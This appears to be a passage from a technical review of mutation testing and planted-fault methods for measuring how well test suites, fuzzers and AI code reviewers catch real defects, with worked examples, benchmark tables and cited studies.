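Shu and colleagues tested other models on 3,302 pairs of Java programs and 1,088 pairs in C. Small code models that they had trained on labelled examples did best, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of about 87% for Java and 92% for C. GPT-4, prompted without examples, scored 54% and 19%. These scores average the results for equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, so they aren't comparable with Meta's. The prompted models are old, and current ones would probably do better. A fair test of current models would need both equivalent and non-equivalent pairs,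 like the 2,400 pairs in *EquiBench* (2025).

### How a weak filter distorts a reviewer's score

Suppose a tester has 100 variants, 75 defective and 25 equivalent, and filters them with a detector that performs at Meta's lower figures.

| | Equivalent | Defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Discarded | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Remaining | 13 | 72 | 85 |

A recall of 0.47 means the detector finds about 12 of the 25 equivalent variants. A precision of 0.79 means these 12 make up 79% of the variants it discards, so it discards about 15, including about 3 that are not equivalent.

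The tester gives the remaining 85 variants to a reviewer and assumes that all are defective. The reviewer catches 95% of the truly defective ones, or about 68, and rightly accepts the 13 equivalent ones. The score is 68 out of 85, or 80%, so the reviewer's miss rate appears to be 20% when it is really 5%.

The error also means that a reviewer that rejected every variant without reading it would score 100%. With Meta's higher figures, only about one equivalent variant would remain, and the careful reviewer would score about 94%.

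A tester can correct the score without finding every equivalent variant. If a share *e* of the set is equivalent and the reviewer accepts all of those, then

measured catch rate = true catch rate × (1 − *e*)

In the example, *e* is 13/85, or about 15%, and 0.95 × 0.85 gives the measured 80%. The tester can estimate *e* by having experts read a random sample. Wang and colleagues had two people read each of 577 surviving variants. This took each person about 13 hours, or 80 seconds per variant, and the two mostly agreed. At that pace, each expert would need a little over two hours to read 100 variants, though unfamiliar or complicated code would take longer.

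### The faults that test-based filtering removes

Many of the generators in earlier sections avoid equivalent variants by keeping only variants that fail an existing test. This guarantees a difference in behaviour, but it also removes every fault that the tests overlook, and those are the faults a safety tester wants. For example, if all the payment tool's tests start from zero spending, the filter throws away the payment-only variant.

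Suppose a generator makes 100 defective variants and the existing tests catch 80. A reviewer catches 76 of those 80, but only 8 of the 20 that the tests miss. A tester who keeps only the 80 will measure a miss rate of 5%. Over all 100 variants, the miss rate is 16%. If the company always runs its tests before the review, the reviewer only needs to catch the other 20, and it misses 60% of them.

These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues' data show how much such a filter can discard. They examined 95 variants written by GPT-4o that had survived the existing tests. Only 11 were equivalent to the original code. The other 84 behaved differently, and 53 of those were in code that no test ran. A tester who discarded all the survivors to remove the 11 equivalent variants would have lost the other 84 too.

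Keeping only the variants that pass the tests creates the opposite problem, because equivalent variants always pass. They made up 12% of the variants that passed, but only 3% of a sample taken before any were removed.

The selection effect is most extreme when the tester filters variants with the same check that the experiment is meant to measure. If the tester discards as harmless every variant that a reviewer accepts, the reviewer's miss rate will be zero however bad the reviewer is. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on automatic checks for AI agents, states the rule: "do not automate equivalence exclusion using the artefact you are measuring". Using one language model as both equivalence detector and reviewer carries a milder version of this risk, since the model may overlook the same faults in both roles.

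### Stronger hidden tests and other ways out

One solution is to require that a variant pass the ordinary tests but fail at least one test in a larger set that the generator never sees. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* with 542 short Python problems from two collections. Problems in the first collection had about eight ordinary tests each, and the hidden set was 80 times as large. Those in the second had three ordinary tests each, and the hidden set was 35 times as large.

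The researchers showed the generator the ordinary tests and asked for a subtle bug that would pass them. On the first collection, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 144 of 164 problems. When it couldn't see the tests, it succeeded on 20, and most of its failures were bugs that the ordinary tests caught. Allowing up to three attempts with feedback raised its successes from 20 to 137, so a generator can also find gaps in the tests by trial and error.

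Even the hidden tests missed some faults. Across both collections, 65 of Gemini's variants passed every test. One of the researchers read them and classed 49 as real faults, 9 as harmless and 7 as ambiguous. One real fault, in a function that counts how often a piece of text occurs in a longer one, appeared only when the piece was empty. One ambiguous variant was of a function that merges three dictionaries, where the task didn't specify which value to keep if two dictionaries had the same key. The hidden tests caught another 443 of Gemini's faults. They therefore missed about 10% of the real faults that got past the ordinary tests, so they reduced the selection effect but didn't remove it.

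Generating the variants was quick. With GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, each confirmed fault on the first collection took about 37 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for a rule-based tool that had to make and test far more variants. The main burden is the hidden tests. Kiele and colleagues could use an existing set for small, self-contained functions, but a company would have to build its own for a large system. It would also have to keep those tests out of its everyday test suite, where they could catch real bugs.

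A tester without a hidden test suite can try to prove each fault separately. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) started with 60,780 rule-based variants of three large Python projects and removed those that the projects' own tests caught. It kept a remaining variant only if a language model could write, within eight attempts, a test that passed on the correct code and failed on the variant. This method keeps faults that the existing tests miss, but it favours those that a language model can expose. If the reviewer is a similar model, its measured miss rate will probably be too low.

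The tester can also write down a requirement and check it directly. For the payment tool, a program could simulate thousands of days of random payments and check that the total allowed each day never exceeds the limit. The payment-only variant would soon fail. This addresses the fourth check as well as the third, because any failure violates the requirement. But one requirement rarely covers everything. For example, a tool that refused every payment would pass.

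Some variants will still be undecided, and the tester can report how much they could change the miss rate. Suppose 80 variants are confirmed as defective and 20 are undecided, and a reviewer accepts 4 of the first group and 15 of the second. If the 15 are harmless and the 5 that the reviewer rejected are defective, the miss rate is 4 out of 85, or about 5%. If the 15 are defective and the 5 are harmless, it is 19 out of 95, or 20%. When that range is too wide, an expert can first read the 15 undecided variants that the reviewer accepted, since they account for most of the uncertainty.

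## How closely do generated faults resemble real ones?

A variant can be defective and still be unlike any mistake a programmer would make. Researchers compare generated faults with real ones by the text of the change or by the tests that fail, and the two methods can give different results. In the payment tool, `0 + payment <= limit` looks odd but behaves exactly like the payment-only rule. The rule `spent + payment < limit` wrongly refuses a payment that brings the total exactly to the limit. It looks like an ordinary slip, but its behavior is very different from that of the payment-only rule.

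The kind of resemblance that matters depends on what the variant is used to test. A variant used to evaluate a test suite only has to behave like a real fault, but one used to evaluate a reviewer also has to look like a real fault.

### Measuring resemblance

One measure of a textual change is the *edit distance between syntax trees*. A syntax tree arranges code into nested parts. In the payment rule, `<=` is at the top, with `+` and `limit` below it, and `spent` and `payment` below the `+`. The edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and modifications of parts that turn one tree into the other. Replacing `<=` with `<` modifies one part, so the distance is 1. The payment-only rule deletes `+` and `spent`, so its distance is 2.

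To compare behaviour, researchers run the same tests on the real bug and on the variant. Suppose an engineer really did write the payment-only rule by mistake, and the tool has five tests, all with a limit of 100:

| Version | A: spent 90, payment 20 | B: spent 100, payment 1 | C: spent 0, payment 20 | D: spent 0, payment 120 | E: spent 80, payment 20 | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug: `payment <= limit` | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes | |
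| `0 + payment <= limit` | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes | 1 |
| `spent <= limit` | fails | fails | passes | fails | passes | 0.82 |
| Crashes on every call | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | 0.63 |
| `spent + payment < limit` | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails | 0 |

The *Ochiai coefficient* in the last column measures how much the two sets of failing tests overlap. If *V* is the set of tests that fail on the variant and *B* is the set that fail on the real bug, then

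Ochiai = |*V* ∩ *B*| / √(|*V*| × |*B*|)

The variant `spent <= limit` fails three tests, including both tests that the real bug fails, so the coefficient is 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. A coefficient of 1 means that the variant and the real bug fail exactly the same tests.

Two simpler measures count overlaps in test failures. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a variant is *coupled* with a real bug if it fails at least one of the tests that expose the bug. The *coupling rate* is the share of variants that are coupled, here three out of four. The *real-bug detection rate* is the share of real bugs for which the generator made at least one coupled variant. The generator "detects" a bug by starting from the repaired code and producing a variant that fails in a similar way, so this rate doesn't measure its ability to find bugs.

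Both measures are easy to satisfy. The crashing version fails every test, so it is coupled with every bug, and one such variant per bug would give a detection rate of 100%. Both measures also compare each variant with one particular bug. The variant `spent + payment < limit` is an ordinary mistake, but it scores 0 because this engineer made a different one.

Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, explain why overlap alone is a poor standard for judging an existing test suite. Overlap can be enough when someone is writing new tests. If a variant fails only test B, a test written to catch it will also catch the real bug. But an existing suite that contains only test A catches the real bug and misses that variant, so the variant makes the suite look worse than it is. The variant `spent <= limit` makes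 a suite that contains only test D look better than it is, because the suite catches the variant and misses the real bug. The Ochiai coefficient penalises both kinds of mismatch, which makes it the better measure for a red team.

### What researchers knew before language models

Andrews (2005) concluded that rule-based variants were similar to real faults, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 1997 that hand-planted errors were generally much easier to find, so the difficulty probably depends on who plants them. The 2005 evidence was limited because all the real faults came from one 5,905-line program. A later replication with a different tool found only a weak relation between catching variants and catching real faults.

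Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, ran a much larger study, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 variants from the rule-based tool Major. For each fault, they compared two test suites that differed only in the test that developers had added or strengthened to expose it. If variants are a good substitute for real faults, the suite that exposes the fault should also kill more variants.

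Adding a test that detects the real fault increased the number of variants detected in 362 of 480 comparisons, or 75%. But a new test can detect more variants simply by running code that no earlier test ran. In the 258 comparisons where coverage stayed the same, the added test increased the number detected only 59% of the time, and by an average of two variants. Where coverage rose, the average increase was 28. Most of the apparent link between detecting a real fault and detecting its variants therefore came from coverage.

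Overall, 73% of the faults were coupled with at least one variant. Just and colleagues read the other 95 and judged that stronger or additional rules could have produced suitable variants for 32 of them. They saw no obvious rule for the remaining 63. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm. In five others, the programmer had called a related but wrong method, such as `getPct`, which returns a percentage, instead of `getCumPct`, which returns a cumulative one. A rule that tried every possible method would create an unmanageable number of variants. A language model can use method names to predict which methods a programmer might confuse, so it should have an advantage on such faults.

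Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites and found that those with higher mutation scores tended to detect more real faults, even after controlling for coverage. This result supports using variants to compare test suites, but it doesn't show that any single variant is realistic.

The researchers selected the 357 faults from 1,179 bug fixes, keeping only those they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated edits. These faults became the core of Defects4J, the collection that most later comparisons use. Those comparisons therefore measure resemblance only to bugs that some test exposes.

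### Does a fault that looks real also behave like a real one?

Many generators learn from the text of past bugs, on the assumption that changes that look like real bugs will also behave like them. Ojdanic and colleagues tested this assumption on 592 faults from Defects4J, using four tools: the rule-based PiTest; IBIR, which applies common repair patterns in reverse; DeepMutation, a neural network trained on about 787,000 bug fixes; and µBERT, which fills in hidden tokens. They measured textual similarity with BLEU, which scores how many short sequences of tokens two texts share, and behavioural similarity with the Ochiai coefficient.

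They found almost no relation between the two, with correlations below 0.1. They also sorted the variants into four groups by textual similarity to the real fault and counted the faults for which a group contained at least one variant that failed exactly the same tests:

| Textual similarity to the real fault | Faults matched in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 55.2% |
| Second quarter | 55.6% |
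| Third quarter | 52.7% |
| Highest quarter | 58.0% |

In one of their examples, a programmer forgot to check whether a value was null before using it. A variant that kept the check but replaced its condition with `true` behaved identically to the real bug, yet had a BLEU score of only 0.48 against it.

DeepMutation, which had learned from the text of real bugs, matched the behaviour of 9.8% of the faults it worked on, compared with 61% for µBERT, 65% for PiTest and 76% for IBIR. Part of the gap arose because DeepMutation produced far fewer variants. But when the researchers limited the other tools to the same number of variants, each still matched more than 40% of the faults. DeepMutation tended to replace too much code at once, and its variants failed ten more tests on average than those of the other tools.

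The study has two weak points. Almost all the variants had BLEU scores near 0.95, because a variant shares nearly all its code with the faulty program, and such a narrow range makes any relation hard to see. The researchers did find the same pattern among variants in the methods that the repairs had changed. The behavioural measure is also coarse. Only 114 of the 592 faults had more than one failing test, so for most of them, "the same behaviour" means failing the same single test. If test A were the payment tool's only test, `spent <= limit` would get a perfect score against the payment-only bug, even though it allows a payment of 120 that the real bug would block.

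A generator that reproduces the style of past bugs may be useful in red-teaming for testing reviewers, but its variants need a separate check before anyone uses them to judge a test suite.

### A comparison on 851 real bugs

Wang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of language models with older tools. They used 605 bugs from 2006 to 2019 in 12 Defects4J projects, and 246 from ConDefects, a collection of faulty answers to programming contests held between March and June 2024. Each tool received the repaired code and made variants within three lines of the original bug's location. Together they produced more than 700,000 variants.

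The older tools were PiTest and Major, which apply fixed rules, and µBERT and LEAM, which use small models. LEAM's model was trained on real bugs and their repairs. The researchers also tested the infilling tool LLMorpheus and BugFarm, which changes lines that get little attention from a code model, each with GPT-4o and with DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. They also wrote their own prompt, LLMut, and tried it with seven models. In it, they gave the model the whole method, the code to change and six examples of real bugs from another collection, and asked for about one variant per line of code.

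| Method and model | Real bugs detected | Coupling rate | Compiled | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiTest | 40.1% | 23.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Major | 66.9% | 38.9% | 97.6% | 0% |
| LEAM | 63.9% | 38.1% | 44.5% | 2.3% |
| µBERT | 60.5% | 47.3% | 26.5% | 1.7% |
| BugFarm, DeepSeek-V3 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 77.5% | 4.5% |
| LLMorpheus, DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 52.0% | 68.1% | 6.9% |
| LLMut, GPT-4o | 89.9% | 50.6% | 76.4% | 7.8% |
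| LLMut, DeepSeek-V3 | 91.1% | 50.8% | 77.6% | 7.5% |
| LLMut, StarChat (16 billion parameters) | 38.5% | 34.0% | 16.4% | 12.8% |

LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 detected 775 of the 851 bugs, and Major detected 569. The results depended on both the language model and the method. LLMut did worse than PiTest with StarChat, a small model from 2023, and BugFarm detected fewer bugs than Major even with DeepSeek-V3.

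The higher detection rate came with drawbacks. Nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's variants didn't compile, and about 8% repeated the original code or another variant. GPT-4o took 1.3 seconds per variant, while Major took 0.08. The researchers also read a sample of 96 variants from each tool and found 3 equivalent ones from GPT-4o, 6 from DeepSeek-V3 and 2 from Major, which are too few to rank the tools. Compilation failures and duplicates are easy to filter automatically, so the main drawback is the computing time.

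Changing the prompt made little difference. On a subset of 306 bugs, GPT-4o detected 85.0% with the standard LLMut prompt, 84.7% without the six examples and 83.1% when given the whole file. The prompt therefore probably doesn't explain LLMut's large lead over LLMorpheus on the same model. LLMorpheus changes only conditions, loop headers and function calls, and some bugs have few of these within three lines.

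### Why a higher detection rate isn't the same as more realistic variants

A generator can detect many bugs by producing a large and varied set of variants, even if only a few resemble any real bug. Wang and colleagues controlled for set size by cutting every tool's output to 11,397 variants, about 13 per bug. LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 still detected 89.2% of the bugs and Major 68.8%, so LLMut's lead doesn't come from producing more variants.

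The test doesn't rule out variety as the explanation, and LLMut's variants were more varied than Major's. With DeepSeek-V3, LLMut introduced 49 kinds of syntax element that the original code hadn't used at that spot, such as new method calls and conditions, while Major introduced two. The coupling rates also point to variety. LLMorpheus had a slightly higher coupling rate than LLMut on the same model but detected far fewer bugs. LLMut did better because it made at least one coupled variant for many more bugs.

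Wang and colleagues also sorted the variants by which tests they failed. The table combines some of their categories:

| What happened in the tests | Major | LLMut, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No test failed | 47.9% | 25.1% |
| Only tests unrelated to the real bug failed | 13.2% | 24.1% |
| Exactly the same tests failed as for the real bug | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| Some other overlap with the real bug | 29.3% | 39.6% |

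About one in nine of LLMut's variants failed exactly the same tests as the real bug, barely more than Major's. With GPT-4o, the share was 6.8%, lower than Major's. LLMut's higher coupling rate comes largely from having fewer variants that passed every test. Among the variants that failed at least one test, 75% of Major's were coupled with the real bug, compared with 68% of LLMut's. A variant that breaks more of the program fails more tests, so it is more likely to fail one that the real bug also fails.

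This explanation fits an experiment in which the researchers asked GPT-4o to combine several changes in each variant. On a small set of bugs, the coupling rate rose from 38% to 51%, but the detection rate stayed at 93%. The share of variants that compiled fell from 82% to 70%.

The average Ochiai coefficient looks better for the language model, at 0.60 for LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.36 for Major, but these averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. On the contest bugs, the paper reports that Major's variants had an average coefficient of at least 0.8 for 150 bugs, but that Major detected only 138. A variant can't closely resemble a bug in behaviour without failing any of the tests that expose it, so the Ochiai averages are weaker evidence than the counts of failing tests.

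All of these measures also miss some realistic faults. In one Defects4J program, GPT replaced the variable `rightBlock` with `leftBlock`, a mistake a programmer could easily make. The test for the historical bug at that location still passed, so the variant wasn't coupled with the bug. A red team would probably still want to keep the variant.

How much this matters depends on how a red team uses the variants. A team looking for gaps in a test suite can use the whole set, and a set that touches 91% of known bugs is better than one that touches 67%. A team estimating a miss rate usually draws a sample and counts every variant equally. Most variants in that sample will behave differently from the historical bugs, whichever tool made them.

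### A newer generator that detects more bugs

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, a later paper by mostly the same researchers, tried to make the variants more specific to each program. Their system, SMART, has three parts:

- It splits a method into smaller pieces along its loops and conditions, and asks for variants of one piece at a time.
- It searches a collection of 130,000 real bugs and repairs for code similar to that piece, and puts the six closest examples in the prompt.
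- It uses models that the researchers had trained further on 13,760 variants coupled with real bugs, all laid out in the same format as the prompt.

In one case, the search found a real bug in which a programmer had confused rows with columns. The model then replaced a call to `getRowCount` with a call to `getColumnCount` in the target program. Just and colleagues had found no workable rule for this kind of fault, in which a program calls the wrong method.

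The researchers tested SMART on 1,991 Java bugs, 701 from Defects4J and 1,290 from ConDefects. Averaged over the models they tried, the results were:

| | LLMorpheus | LLMut | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-bug detection | 32.0% | 57.9% | 92.6% |
| Coupling rate | 52.2% | 53.1% | 54.9% |
| Average Ochiai coefficient | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The newer method's detection rate was 35 percentage points higher than LLMut's, while its coupling rate was less than two points higher. Again, the newer method mostly spread its coupled variants over more bugs.

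Much of the gain came from getting the models to produce usable variants. LLMut with GPT-4o detected only 29.9% of the Defects4J bugs and 7.4% of the contest bugs here, compared with about 90% in the earlier study. The tools now had to work on whole methods instead of a few lines around the bug. When asked for 46,873 variants of the Defects4J code, GPT-4o returned 6,519 usable answers. With SMART's smaller pieces and retrieved examples, but no extra training, it returned 17,579, and its detection score rose to 89.4%. Splitting the code helped more than the retrieved examples or the extra training did, but it raised the average number of requests per method from one to 4.6.

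The two studies' detection scores aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 study counted bugs, while Wang, Deng and colleagues measured the share of bug-revealing tests that also kill at least one variant. The drop for GPT-4o is still too large to ignore. A tester who doesn't know where a real bug would occur should not expect the 90% that LLMut reached when it worked within three lines of a real bug.

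The extra training made small models competitive. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 scored 93.6% for detection on Defects4J, so a company could run a good generator on its own computers and keep its code private.

### Could the models have remembered the bugs?

The Defects4J benchmark has been public since 2014, so a model may have seen its bugs in training and could reproduce them from memory. The model's variants would then look more realistic on the benchmark than on a company's private code.

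Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, found that 80% of the code repositories behind Defects4J are in The Stack, a widely used collection of training data. CodeGen, an older model, exactly predicted 82% of the five-token sequences it was tested on from Defects4J's repaired files, 34 percentage points more than on new code. It could also continue one of the repaired files word for word, including the comments. Llama 3.1, a newer model trained on far more text, showed much weaker signs of memorisation.

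Ramos and colleagues tested only whether models had memorized the repaired files. A variant generator is given the repaired file as input, so having memorized it is no advantage. The generator would benefit only from having memorized the faulty version, which is often also public in the project's history.

Wang and colleagues included the contest bugs to deal with this problem. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, before those contests took place. LLMut with GPT-4o detected 208 of the 246 contest bugs (85%) and Major detected 138 (56%), so LLMut kept its advantage on bugs that GPT-4o could not have seen. DeepSeek-V3 came out after the contests, so it may have seen the bugs in training. With either model, LLMorpheus and BugFarm detected fewer contest bugs than Major.

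The researchers also counted variants that were identical to the real bug:

| | Defects4J | Contest bugs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMut, GPT-4o | 63 | 25 |
| Major | 22 | 92 |

The paper takes Major's 92 matches on the contest bugs as a sign that leakage had little influence, since a rule-based tool has no memory of past bugs. But GPT-4o matched more often than Major on the old public bugs and less often on the new ones, which is also consistent with some memorisation. Another possible explanation is that the contest programs contain more of the small mistakes that fixed rules imitate. In either case, exact copies have a limited effect on the results. If GPT-4o had detected 63 of the Defects4J bugs only by copying them, it would still have detected 494 of the 605 (82%) without copying, compared with Major's 431 (71%).

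The contest bugs provide the evidence least affected by memorisation, but they come from short, single-file programs that solve puzzles. Of the code studied, these programs least resemble the software that most red teams would test, such as payment systems and web servers, which are much larger and have many connected parts.

### Human mistakes in Java

All three comparisons on Defects4J measure resemblance to mistakes people made in Java. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ in other languages, which have different rules for types and memory. In C, for example, a fault can corrupt memory without causing a test to fail, which would make the overlap between failing tests less informative.

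None of the studies compares generated variants with the errors of current coding models, although a team that uses such a model needs to know whether its checks catch those errors. There is reason to expect the two to differ. In the benchmark by Choi and colleagues, the models' errors were much harder to repair than the bugs that people had planted. The bugs that Sonwane and colleagues collected from a coding agent usually came with changes to several files, while SMART's prompt limits each variant to one line.

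A team could measure the difference with its own records. It would collect changes by its coding model that later proved wrong and the tests that exposed them, then generate variants of the repaired code. If few variants failed the same tests as the model's own errors, a good Defects4J score would be little reason to trust the generator for that team's purpose.

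## Do results on generated defects carry over to real ones?

A reviewer that catches 95% of planted faults may catch a much smaller share of real ones, even if every planted fault is a mistake a programmer could make. This happens when hard-to-spot faults are more common among the real faults than among the planted ones.

Suppose a reviewer catches every obvious fault in a payment system and half of the subtle ones:

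| Faults | Obvious | Subtle | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 90% | 10% | 95% |
| Real | 30% | 70% | 65% |

The reviewer is equally good in both rows, but it misses 5% of the planted faults and 35% of the real ones. Real faults that reach a reviewer are often subtle, because the programmer and the tests have already removed many of the obvious ones.

These numbers are invented, but researchers have run the same checkers on planted and real faults. Two of their experiments, one with AI reviewers and one with fuzzers, showed a gap in the same direction. The experimental setup caused part of the apparent gap in both.

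### Real and planted faults in the same chip designs

Yasir Mahmud built *RTLReviewBench* to test whether language models can judge a chip design by reading it. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules (building blocks of a chip) written in the language Verilog. The modules in a pair have the same specification, inputs and outputs, but one is correct and the other is faulty. A reviewer sees the specification and one module, and must call the module correct or buggy without running it.

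Ninety-seven of the faulty modules are failed attempts by code-writing models to implement the specification. Engineers planted the other 17 faults by hand. Mahmud simulated every module and kept a pair only if the correct module passed its tests and the faulty one failed.

The failed attempts come from Zhu and Ranawat's *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (2026). They asked models to repair the faulty modules and found that a correct repair doesn't prove the model noticed the fault. GPT-5.5 produced a correct module in 81.5% of cases when given the specification and the faulty code, and in 76.9% when given only the specification. Asking for a verdict avoids this problem because a reviewer can't succeed by rewriting the module from scratch.

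Twelve models reviewed all 228 modules. The table shows six of them:

| Model | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the faults. False alarms were much more common. Together, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times.

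For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a version with a single mechanical change, such as a plus sign swapped for a minus or a reversed comparison. The models reviewed these too:

| | Real faults | Planted faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty modules accepted | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The models caught 94.4% of the real faults and 98.2% of the planted ones, so they missed real faults about three times as often. Both runs used the same correct modules, so the small change in the false-alarm rate gives a rough idea of how much the models' answers vary by chance.

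Mahmud suggests that a mechanical change stands out because it alters one visible token, whereas a model writes its mistakes into code that looks right as a whole. In one real failure, the specification required the circuit to change state only on a clock tick, but the model wrote a reset that took effect immediately. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted this module, its only miss among the 114.

The gap remains without Llama, which accounted for 9 of the 28 misses on real faults and 4 of the 9 on planted ones. The other eleven models missed real faults in 19 of 462 judgments and planted ones in 5 of 462. But all of these judgments concern the same 42 designs, so a few unusually hard faults could account for many of the misses. No single model's accuracy differed significantly between the two sets after correction for multiple comparisons.

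The comparison also has a narrow scope. The planted faults were single-operator edits of six kinds, so the result doesn't show whether faults from language-model infilling would be easier to catch than real ones. The real faults on the 42 designs were all failures of code-writing models, so the result is weak evidence about human engineers' mistakes. The modules were also short, ranging from 6 to 134 lines across the whole benchmark.

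### Six wrong labels that doubled the miss rate

The benchmark originally had 120 pairs, and the models appeared to miss 118 faults. Mahmud then examined modules that had failed only a few of their test comparisons. Six of the "faulty" modules behaved the same as the correct ones and had failed only because of how the simulator works.

Three of the modules contained an explicit time delay. Their logic was correct, but in the simulation their output arrived too late for the test. The other three failed because of how the simulation started. One of these copied its input to its output, but the simulator didn't run it until the input first changed, so 2 of 100 comparisons failed. All twelve models judged this module correct, and the benchmark counted all twelve judgments as misses.

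These six pairs produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses, and removing them cut the miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. The pairs had also created a false pattern in which most models seemed to share a weakness, missing 30% to 50% of the faults from one generator. All of those misses came from the three modules with delays.

Some wrong labels may remain, because the audit covered only modules with few failed comparisons. One module labeled correct contradicts its own specification, and the benchmark still counts all twelve models' rejections of it as false alarms.

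Zhu and Ranawat found the same problem on a larger scale. They checked 158 attempted repairs by both simulation and formal proof. The simulator rejected 39 repairs that the proofs showed to be correct, because it compared the outputs before the circuits had been properly reset. Giving the model a specification lowered its measured success rate from 76% to 65% in simulation, but raised it from 90% to 99% when the repairs were checked by proof.

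Errors like these can exaggerate the difference between real and planted faults. A tester who makes a mechanical change knows what should be wrong, but a module from a real project may be labeled "faulty" only because a test failed. If the test was wrong, a reviewer who correctly accepts the module is scored as having missed a fault.

### Catching a fault for the wrong reason

A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch most faults, real or planted. GPT-4.1's miss rate of 1.8% is less impressive because it also rejected 58.8% of the correct modules.

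Mahmud therefore had two of the twelve models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, check the explanations behind all 1,309 correct rejections, without telling them which model had written each one. Both still rated explanations from their own companies' models more favourably. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, settled disagreements. About 94% of the explanations named the real fault. The checkers marked 50 explanations as making false claims about the code, and a person confirmed 48 of these. Llama rejected 74% of the faulty modules, but it explained the fault correctly in only 41% of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module with the immediate reset, but they objected to a piece of code that the language allows, and neither mentioned the reset.

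The miss rate also depends on how the tester asks for the verdict. The models normally gave the verdict before the reason. When Mahmud reversed the order and told them to trace the logic step by step, GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3% and its accuracy rose by 16 points, but its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Apparently it had caught some of the earlier defects only because it tended to reject. A miss rate therefore applies only to the model and prompt that produced it, and a tester should report it with the false-alarm rate.

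### Fuzzers that found planted bugs but no real ones

Bundt and colleagues tested eight fuzzers, which search for inputs that crash a program, on 20 programs with planted bugs. LAVA planted most of the bugs. The experiments took 733,000 processor hours.

In the 16 programs from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs. Most of the bugs they missed were in one program whose planted bugs may have been impossible to trigger. Three of the 16 programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported real bugs, none of which the fuzzers found.

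Part of this gap came from the setup. LAVA's bugs crash a program without help, so the researchers didn't use a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer. Most of the real bugs need one to become visible. All 17 real bugs in tcpdump with a known triggering input also required command-line options that the researchers hadn't used, so the fuzzers could not have found them however long they ran.

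Another reason was the location of the bugs. LAVA plants bugs along the path that a program takes on an ordinary input file. In the three programs with known real bugs, about 85% of the planted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Two real bugs in the program `file` would have been visible without a memory-error detector, but to reach them, an input had to pass through at least two functions off the ordinary input's path. In the database program SQLite, the inputs that trigger the known real bugs run 10,454 blocks of code, and the fuzzers never reached about a third of them.

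Many of the planted bugs also depended on LAVA's magic values. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs by itself and 655 when it had a list of the constants in each program. Real bugs rarely depend on a single stored value, so the same list would help much less in finding them.

The programs' history matters too. People had fuzzed `file` for years and fixed the bugs that fuzzers find easily, so the real bugs left in it were hard for fuzzers to find. The planted bugs had never been filtered this way. A checker's catch rate on real faults therefore depends on which checks were run before it.

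For these reasons, zero out of 50 is not an estimate of how many real bugs a fuzzer would find in a new program. Bundt and colleagues mention a later experiment in which improved fuzzers found three of the four known bugs in `file`, but only occasionally and never more than one per 24-hour run.

### When planted faults are harder than real ones

Tests can also catch fewer hand-planted faults than mechanically generated ones. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) used random sets of 100 tests for each of eight programs. In the only program with real faults, a typical set caught 76% of the real faults and 75% of the mechanical ones. In the other seven, which had hand-planted faults, the sets caught on average 63% to 93% of the hand-planted faults and 90% to 99% of the mechanical ones.

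The hand-planted faults were hard because the people who prepared them had thrown out those that too many tests caught. A generator rewarded for bugs that are hard to repair could also end up producing hard faults. A checker tested on those faults could then look worse than it would be in ordinary work.

### Estimating how many faults remain

The difference in difficulty matters most when a tester uses planted faults to estimate how many real ones are left. Suppose a tester plants *S* faults, and a search finds *v* of them along with *n* real faults. If both kinds are equally hard to find, then

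estimated number of real faults = *n* × *S* / *v*

Suppose a search finds 45 of 50 planted faults and 18 real ones. If it finds real faults at the same 90% rate as planted ones, the estimated total is 18 / 0.9 = 20 real faults, so 2 remain. But if it finds only 60% of real faults, there were 18 / 0.6 = 30, and 12 remain.

| Share of real faults caught | Real faults in total | Still undiscovered |
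|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 2 |
| 75% | 24 | 6 |
| 60% | 30 | 12 |
| 30% | 60 | 42 |

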